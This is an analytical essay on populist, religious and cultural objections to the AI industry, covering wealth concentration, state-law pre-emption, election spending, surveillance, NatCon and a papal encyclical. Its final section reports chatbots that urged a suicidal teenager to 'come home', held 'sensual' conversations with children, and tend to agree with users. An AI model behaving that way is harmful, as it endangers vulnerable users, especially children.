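Populists believe that when workers lose bargaining power to AI, a very small group of people gains it. They often treat three complaints as one: a few owners collect the gains from AI, a few executives make decisions that affect everyone, and the industry writes its own rules. Any one of these could be true without the others. A company could hand all its profits to the public and still decide alone what to build, and Congress could impose strict safety rules that left a few shareholders as rich as before. The complaints also call for different remedies. A windfall tax, for example, would spread the gains without giving anyone outside the companies a say in what they build.

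### Who collects the gains

In *Governing AI’s Creative Destruction*, a commentary for the European Center for Populism Studies, Ozturk (2026) warns that the benefits of AI may go to powerful firms and the owners of capital while households bear the financial costs and environmental harm. Official statistics do not yet distinguish gains due to AI from other gains.

The best evidence available concerns share ownership. In the Federal Reserve's recent figures, the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold directly or through funds, and the poorer half own about 1%. If those holdings rose in value by $1 trillion and every household gained in proportion to what it owns, a household in the richest tenth would gain about $65,000 on average and one in the poorer half about $150. Counting workplace pensions, which the Fed's figures leave out, would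 narrow the gap somewhat. A change of $1 trillion is realistic in this industry. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, lost roughly that much market value within days in November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

However, technologies also benefit people other than shareholders. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created in the second half of the twentieth century. Rivals copied them, prices fell, and customers got most of the rest. Populists can answer that AI may be different, because very few companies can afford to train a leading model, and that cheaper legal advice does not compensate a paralegal who cannot find work. A small minority owns most of the industry, but nobody yet knows how the wider benefits will be shared.

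### Who makes the decisions

Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* argues that the central feature of the AI boom may be that very few people are directing it. It also suggests that AI may have become a symbol of a society in which "tech lords" make the big decisions for their own benefit.

There is good evidence that few people can overrule these executives. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which had a legal duty to the company's charitable mission, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after investors and nearly all the staff took his side, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. At Nvidia, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 during a security scandal, and five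 days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that it reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed the directors.

Executives have less freedom than these cases suggest, because a company that stops building loses customers to one that continues. Their employees can also restrain them. But competition does not give the public a say in their decisions, and it may strengthen the populist complaint, since a few people are deciding for everyone and none of them feels able to stop.

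### The attempt to bar state AI laws

Populists who say that the industry writes its own rules can point to its campaign for federal pre-emption, a national law that would stop states from making their own AI rules. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most AI-specific rules in the US come from the states. Without those state rules, companies would have few such obligations.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's Commerce committee, floated a ban on state AI rules at a hearing in May 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman told him that it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Republicans then put a ten-year ban into Trump's bill of tax and spending cuts. They later changed it so that only states that held off on regulating AI could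 receive federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, said $42 billion in broadband money was at stake. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

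Conservatives opposed the proposed federal ban on state AI regulation because it took power from the states. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led a letter to Congress from 17 Republican governors who opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general also opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep state laws that protect children, and one that protects Nashville's musicians from AI copies of their voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, threatened to vote against the whole bill that contained the ban, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

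On the left, consumer groups such as Public Citizen argued that states had protected people while Congress had not. They and AI safety campaigners called the ban a gift to companies that wanted to avoid accountability. So did Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban would give companies a licence to sell dangerous products. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal one, both opposed the ban.

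Cruz and Blackburn then agreed on a shorter ban. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains that it would have lasted five years and exempted certain state laws. Blackburn withdrew from the agreement because of problems with the ban's wording and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove it. After four in the morning on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

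Senators opposed pre-emption less firmly than that total suggests. Cruz voted to strike his own measure after the deal collapsed, and Brown and O'Brien quote the head of a children's advocacy group who thought the ban had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. Still, a Republican-controlled Senate had rejected a measure that the largest technology companies and the White House's advisers wanted.

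#### Later attempts

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and Trump promoted the idea on social media, according to the Center for American Progress. The proposal divided Republicans. Ron DeSantis called it "a subsidy to Big Tech", StateScoop reported. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded on 2 December that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) quotes Joe Allen, an ally of Steve Bannon, as saying that handing AI to technology companies and an ineffective Congress would be a disaster for the president.

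Trump signed Executive Order 14365 nine days later. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, as Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has repeatedly pointed out. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his campaign.

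The administration then pressured individual states. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager. The bill would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator and won the primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

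The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires companies to disclose their use of AI. Butler's group said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI bill even though a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

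Congress tried pre-emption a third time in March 2026, when Republican leaders and the White House hoped to attach it to children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026). The same week, the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It wanted Congress to pass a law based on the framework by the end of the year, according to Proskauer (2026).

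The next proposals offered federal rules in exchange for pre-empting state laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze in a House draft. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would require them to publish information about risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents, and would stop states from adding their own obligations in those three areas.

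Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the bill's pre-emption from a ceiling into a floor, which would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. For example, if federal law gave companies 15 days to report a safety incident, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow more than 15. A ceiling would override the three-day rule. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The National Governors Association asked Congress on 22 November to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

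There is a reasonable case for a single rule. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in Washington on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do so. He said inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports Fiefia's reply that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

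The association's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much less persuasive. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The concern for small firms also does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, because small firms do not train models of the size it covers.

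The episode supports a narrower complaint than "the industry writes its own rules". The companies have not persuaded Congress to pass the law they wanted, but they have had more success blocking or weakening rules, especially when the White House helped.

### Industry money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, copied the strategy of a crypto industry super PAC called Fairshake. It aims to build a very large fund, punish candidates who want stricter rules, and support friendly candidates in both parties. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, said the aim was to intimidate lawmakers.

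*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a political network with a main committee, one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. The network's largest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

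A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stricter rules. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), his company, Anthropic, gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. A separate group, the Guardrails Alliance, describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

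The two large networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June, and Leading the Future's part in his defeat is probably its best-known success. But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts the spending at $8 million against Bores and $15 million for him. (The total is higher than Sledge's, probably because the groups' own figures count more than their election filings do.) His defeat is weak evidence that AI money decides elections, since his side spent nearly twice as much.

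After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The largest exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future and an allied committee supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

The best-documented cases, several of which come from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, are these:

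| Race | Group and candidate | Amount | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | $8 million | Bores lost | NDTV Profit |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Public First, for Alex Bores | $15 million | Bores lost | NDTV Profit |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an ally, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Graham lost | NDTV Profit, UA.News |
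| Florida, governor | Leading the Future, for Byron Donalds (Republican) | Over $2 million | Donalds won | NDTV Profit |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | $960,000 | Marques lost the general election | White |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost | White |
| California 34th district | Guardrails Alliance, against Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | Over $1 million | Gomez lost | UA.News |

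Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, spent at least $54 million in total. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future had a much higher success rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards loyal politicians and raises a group's success rate.

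Competitive races give a better test, and White found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve called. But most of the money on the losing side was the more than $64 million that the crypto industry spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio. It was also a very good year for Democrats, and most of the AI industry's riskier bets were on Republicans. The results therefore show that AI money was not enough to elect those candidates, but they don't show that it hurt them.

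Musk spent over $445 million, far more than both AI networks combined. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of that went to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million across the whole election, mainly to Republicans. Musk owns an AI company, but his political interests extend well beyond AI, so his donations are better evidence that a few rich people have extraordinary access to politics than that the industry is buying particular AI rules.

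Money does not guarantee loyalty either. Donalds supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a further planned donation of $25 million. Even so, blocking legislation takes fewer allies than passing it. AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, as Leading the Future spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election, and Democrats will have 56 in January.

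### Whether extinction warnings serve the industry

Some critics think the industry's warnings about extinction serve the same elite. Some of them see the warnings as marketing. Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2023 that companies benefit when people are afraid of AI, because a firm that says its product could end the world is also advertising its power. Others see the warnings as a way to shut out smaller competitors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's AI research team, said that year that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models.

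Marc Andreessen made a similar charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal sales. Andreessen casts sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. He now funds the main campaign against strict AI rules, so he has an interest in this argument too.

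Safety rules could plausibly favor large AI companies over small ones. If every developer had to pay for a $5 million audit, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up might close. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave critics some reason for suspicion in May 2023, when he suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models.

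Many of the people who warn about extinction, however, have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose company shares that made up most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. The idea is also much older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Independent academics as well as company chiefs signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, so readers cannot infer every signatory's motive from the statement alone.

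Companies have also fought binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, although it applied only to very expensive models. OpenAI's president donated to a group that fights regulation, which would be odd if the company's leaders wanted regulation to keep out rivals. The rules that safety campaigners support are also poorly suited to keeping out rivals. The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and Utah's bill put the heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. A fixed threshold could still cover smaller firms later, as computing gets cheaper.

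This reply works against the charge about shutting out rivals, but much less well against the charge of marketing. A company that uses fear as publicity would want the fear without the rules, so it would oppose regulation. Anthropic differs because it warns of catastrophe and also pays for campaigns in favour of regulation, though it could benefit if customers came to see it as the responsible company. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits, as when a locksmith warns about burglars. The question of whether AI could cause extinction has to be settled by evidence about AI, not by the motives of the people who warn about it.

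Populists can also make their complaint without accusing anyone of lying, by arguing that an executive who believes his own warnings is worse than one who exaggerates them. The Algorithmic Bridge, in an essay after the midterms, imagines a construction worker asking why companies that expect a catastrophe keep building. The usual answer is that somebody less careful would build it instead, which the essay argues persuades almost nobody outside the industry. It compares AI's leaders to the railway barons, who it says transformed the world and still deserved the anger they attracted. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, used the same theme in his victory speech when he described technology tycoons who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

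### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

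This looks like the clearest case of an industry regulating itself. The same administration was trying to strike down state laws, and if it had succeeded everywhere, promises like these would have been the main safeguard. But voluntary promises do not show that the companies controlled the government. The Biden administration obtained similar commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, then issued an executive order that required some developers to report safety tests. Several company leaders had also publicly called for slower development earlier in September, but the Accord does not include this, so on that point the president gave them less regulation than some of them had said they wanted.

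The Accord is poor evidence for the theory about smaller rivals, since it imposes nothing on them. It better supports the marketing theory, because signing required little of the companies and made them look responsible. The Accord would count for more if the auditors published their findings or if a company faced consequences for failing an audit. If companies cite it as a reason not to pass a law, the populist reading becomes much stronger.

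### How to tell capture from ordinary lobbying

Companies are entitled to lobby, as are trade unions, churches and safety campaigners. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people use the word "capture" too easily. They say a critic must define what the public interest requires, show that a policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to cause it. They also distinguish the older idea of capture, in which companies use regulation to keep out competitors, from "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken the regulation that applies to them. Populists mostly fear corrosive capture, while Andreessen and Ng were describing the older kind.

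By this test, the campaign for pre-emption in Congress was ordinary lobbying. The intention was plain, but opponents could see the proposal and defeated it, so the policy did not change. Colorado is closer to capture, because the state weakened its law after xAI sued. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the state might have changed it anyway. In Utah, policy also moved in the direction the industry wanted, but the recorded pressure came from the White House. To call that capture, a critic would need evidence of what companies had asked the White House to do.

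The strongest recent case concerns chip exports. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became close to Trump and spent months lobbying, and in December 2025 the government allowed Nvidia to sell a powerful chip to approved customers in China. They also describe a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating one of Nvidia's large customers for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce Department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. The department put the customer on its trade blacklist only after the scandal became public.

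Researchers would therefore learn more from records of meetings, drafts of bills and the reasons officials gave for dropping a case than from donation totals. The outcome in the new Congress will be hard to interpret without that evidence. A FRONTIER Act with a floor would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate if every Democrat supported it, and Trump could veto it. If it fails, the industry's influence may be the reason, but bills without organised industry opposition also fail for lack of 60 votes.

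## Arguments from liberty, faith and culture

If Congress taxed AI companies heavily, shared the money among all households and guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted one, it would answer most of the complaints about work and wealth. A parent could still object that a chatbot had become her son's closest friend, a civil libertarian could object that the police could follow everyone, and a painter could say that a machine's picture was worthless however good it looked. Some of these objections concern measurable harm, but others rest on beliefs about how people ought to live, which measurement cannot settle.

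### Surveillance and decisions by the state

Governments have long been able to watch some people, but their staff numbers limited how many. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of some 16 million. AI removes that limit because software can read every number plate that passes a camera, or search years of video for one face, at very little extra cost per person.

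The American Civil Liberties Union has campaigned for years against police use of facial recognition. It represented Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches and held for about 30 hours. Officers had run a blurry still from a shop's camera through facial-recognition software, which lists the closest matches in a database, and the list included Williams's old driving-licence photo. In 2024 the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face search alone.

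Large databases make such mistakes likely. If a program wrongly matches one face in 100,000, a search of 10 million photos will flag about 100 innocent people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, tested 189 programs in 2019 and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

Better software reduces these errors but strengthens the wider objection, since a system that never misidentifies anyone would let a government follow everyone. The harm from such surveillance is harder to measure, but there is some evidence of it. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had dropped sharply after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013, even though there was nothing wrong with reading them.

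Some conservatives also worry about AI surveillance. Florida's transport department ordered automatic number-plate readers off state roads in late August 2026, according to shannonjoyradio in *No Dice*, a newsletter that strongly supports Governor Ron DeSantis. DeSantis called the alternative a "digital AI surveillance state", and in October he shared a report of sheriff's deputies misusing plate-reader searches. Removing the readers also makes it harder for police to find stolen cars and missing children.

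Governments also use software to decide who gets benefits or bail. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, took a claimant's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and lawfully claimed benefits for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The government sent a bill and left the claimant to disprove it. By the time the scheme collapsed in 2019, it had unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

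Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. The fault lay in removing the officials who would have noticed the error and in making claimants prove their innocence. Machine learning could make this worse, because the program derives its rule from past cases and officials may be unable to explain it.

But human officials can make worse decisions than software. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues estimated in 2018 that if New York City's judges had followed an algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk, they could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. That would have meant more liberty for the people jailed unnecessarily. A civil libertarian can accept that result and still hold that the state owes anyone facing jail an explanation and an appeal to a person, even if the algorithm is more accurate than a judge.

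### Control over speech

Conservatives spent years accusing social-media companies of suppressing their views, sometimes at the government's request. Chatbots increased their concern. A search engine returns a page of competing links, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer, so the company that trains it can influence what people believe without deleting anything.

They most often cite Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 drew Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms. Google then stopped it from generating pictures of people. The same year, the researcher David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 language models and reported that most scored left of centre. However, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models answered a similar test differently when they were not forced to pick an option. Political slant can be measured, but a questionnaire score is a poor guide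 to how a chatbot will answer a question about taxes.

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that were "ideologically neutral". Civil libertarians object that this gives the government the same power that conservatives had feared Google would have. The order covers only government purchases, but it could affect other customers too, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. The same objection applies to any remedy that has officials define neutrality, whichever party holds office.

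### The National Conservatism conference of 2025

The National Conservatism conference, or NatCon, brings together nationalists and religious conservatives, and several members of Trump's administration have spoken there. It met in Washington from 2 to 4 September 2025. Earlier conferences had treated technology mainly as a matter of censorship, economic power and its effect on American culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). By 2025 technology companies were also part of the Republican coalition. Silicon Valley had allied itself with Trump during the 2024 campaign, after years of attacks from the populist right (UnHerd, 2025).

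Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, who also wants a human operator in every self-driving vehicle, made the hardest attack. In the extracts that Senator Josh Hawley's office published as *ICYMI* (2025), he said that America was founded on the worth and liberty of the common man, that transhumanists rejected the first and that AI threatened the second. He warned of mass unemployment, but he also objected to chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children, and he asked his audience to consider age checks for chatbots. Other speakers concentrated on different harms:

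- Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute mocked young men on the "Tech Right" who were interested in gene-edited babies, and told them to put down their phones and talk to more girls.
- Mike Benz, a former State Department official, spoke about AI and censorship.
- Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, attacked the argument that America must build AI quickly to beat China. He said it asked parents to give up a happier future for their children, and he wanted conservatives to learn from trade unions.
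- Steve Bannon accepted that AI might bring great benefits, but did not want engineers in Silicon Valley "making decisions for the American people".

The sharpest clash appears in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a LessWrong forum post that reproduces parts of a report by The Verge. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, had given a speech comparing technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, told him from the audience that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatives. He called its members globalist, secular and liberal, and said they wanted mass unemployment followed by "UBI-based communism" (UBI is universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone). Miller objected to what people in the industry believe, not to surveillance, which a civil libertarian might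 have raised because Palantir sells data-analysis software to the military and the immigration authorities.

Miller had spoken earlier. He believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but he told the audience that many people found this too speculative, and he spent most of his time on what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that students would stop learning because machines would do their work, that men and women used to perfect artificial partners would no longer want each other, and that people who had lost their faith in God would worship the machine. He called for a global halt to superintelligence development and wanted society to treat the developers as traitors.

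The Verge reported that by the end of the conference nobody seemed to agree with Sankar. But the delegates did not control the party. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* points out that on the day Hawley spoke, Trump received technology executives at the White House and sat next to Mark Zuckerberg.

Some readers of the LessWrong post doubted that the hostility would last. One argued that many of the complaints were about AI disagreeing with conservatives, which a company could fix by training a conservative chatbot, and that the movement would follow Trump if he embraced the industry. Another pointed out that Miller was unrepresentative because he already belonged to the AI safety community. Trump did embrace the industry, but Bannon and DeSantis kept opposing it, and religious conservatives and existential-risk groups began to campaign together. Republican legislators, however, often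 followed Trump, most clearly in Florida.

### The charge of transhumanism

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 to describe the hope that humanity could transcend itself and still be human. The Daily Signal uses it for the idea that people should build technology into their bodies to overcome limits such as ageing and disease. Critics of AI use it more widely, for anyone who would be content for machines to replace humanity. DeSantis said in October 2026 that many AI developers "don't necessarily believe human beings are central" to life on Earth, according to International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI*.

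The charge is true of some people. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that AI would succeed humanity and that people should plan for this instead of resisting it. But Miller's evidence at NatCon was weaker. He said that the industry saw the human species as a biological "bootloader", a small program used only to start a bigger one. The best-known use of that phrase is by Elon Musk, who wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were *not* just the boot loader for digital superintelligence. A few prominent examples cannot show how common the view is among the many thousands of people who build AI.

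The charge also applies to some of the industry's critics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of extinction from AI, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

Hawley argues against transhumanism on the grounds that human limits are good for people. He told NatCon that suffering teaches compassion, and that people are "creatures—not gods". As an argument against technology, this is too broad, since it would also count against anaesthetics. He is more persuasive about equality. He said nobody is entitled to rule over other people, because only God stands above them all. If a few people could buy much longer lives or far greater intelligence, they would have a new excuse to govern the rest. An atheist could share that worry, and evidence could at least partly test it, because it depends on how much enhancements cost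 and who gets them.

### Church statements

Leo XIV said soon after his election in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had written *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 letter that set out the Catholic Church's teaching on industrial work. Leo XIV signed his encyclical on AI on that letter's 135th anniversary, 15 May 2026, and released it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). An encyclical is one of the most authoritative documents a pope can issue.

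Leo denounced the "culture of power" behind the race to build AI and wrote that it was not permissible to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to machines. At the launch he said AI must "be disarmed". PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* notes that this put him in conflict with the Trump administration, which has worked to deregulate AI.

The Catholic argument rests on the belief that God made every person in his image, so a person's worth does not depend on what he or she can do. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), an article from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), quotes the belief that each person is "unique and irreplaceable". On this view, a machine that outperformed a woman at every task would not reduce her worth, and an employer who treated her as worthless because of it would wrong her. Nobody can test this belief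 by experiment, but many secular people hold something similar, since few think that a disabled child matters less than an able one.

The Pope is much less hostile to the industry than Miller. Vatican officials have met technology executives for nearly a decade in a series of conversations called the Minerva Dialogues, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch. DeSantis, also a Catholic, is more suspicious. According to *No Dice*, he called it "very creepy" that Anthropic had approached religious leaders about whether an AI could be a person.

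### Machine-made art and the value of effort

The churches hold that a person's worth does not depend on what she can make, while artists who reject AI are usually defending the act of making. In 2016 engineers showed the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki a crawling figure whose movements AI software had generated, and he called it "an insult to life itself". In March 2025 ChatGPT users posted many pictures on social media in the style of his studio, Ghibli. Many artists also object that companies trained their models on artists' work without permission. Payment could settle that objection, but it would not address Miyazaki's.

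The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the most careful version of the argument in *The New Yorker* in 2024. He wrote that art results from a great many choices. Writing a 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices, while typing a 100-word prompt takes perhaps 100, and the program must fill in the rest by averaging or imitating other writers. The obvious objection is that a camera also fills in most of the picture. The poet Baudelaire attacked photography in 1859 as an enemy of art, and it took people decades to appreciate the choices that photographers make. Chiang allows that someone who worked hard enough with an image generator could make art with it, but he doubts that companies want to sell a tool that demands so much work.

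Audiences often cannot tell AI work from human work. In a 2024 experiment, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people whether poems were by famous poets or by ChatGPT, and the participants did slightly worse than chance. They also rated the AI poems higher, but rated poems lower when told that AI had written them. The results are evidence against the claim that machine-made poems are detectably soulless. But the lower ratings suggest that readers care who wrote a poem, and if they do, passing off AI work as human cheats them. Honest labels would prevent that without stopping anyone from using AI.

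The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained in *After Virtue* (1981) why effort might matter for its own sake. He imagined an adult who pays a child sweets to play chess and more sweets to win. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat. Once he cares about the analytical skill and competitive intensity that chess offers, he defeats only himself by cheating. By the same reasoning, a student who wants only a grade loses nothing by letting a chatbot write her essay, but one who wants to be able to think through a hard question loses the chance to learn how.

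The claim that AI undermines earned skill can partly be tested. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the later loss. The harm to learning therefore depended heavily on the tool's design. If every school used the better tutor, people who value earned skill would have less to object to in the classroom, but they would still think that someone who prompts a program for a symphony has missed something. They may well be right, but their opinion gives them no authority over a neighbour who wants to use AI to make a picture for a birthday card.

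### Children and chatbots

Megan Garcia, the mother who opposed the ban on state AI laws, says her son had a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot before his death. He had told it he was thinking of taking his life, and it urged him to "come home". She settled her lawsuit early in 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide, and OpenAI denies responsibility. The same month, Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta said it had removed those passages.

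The design of these products makes the fear reasonable. A companion chatbot is available at any hour, does not get bored and usually agrees with the user, partly because companies train their models on answers that people liked. A human friend might instead argue with an unhappy teenager or tell his mother.

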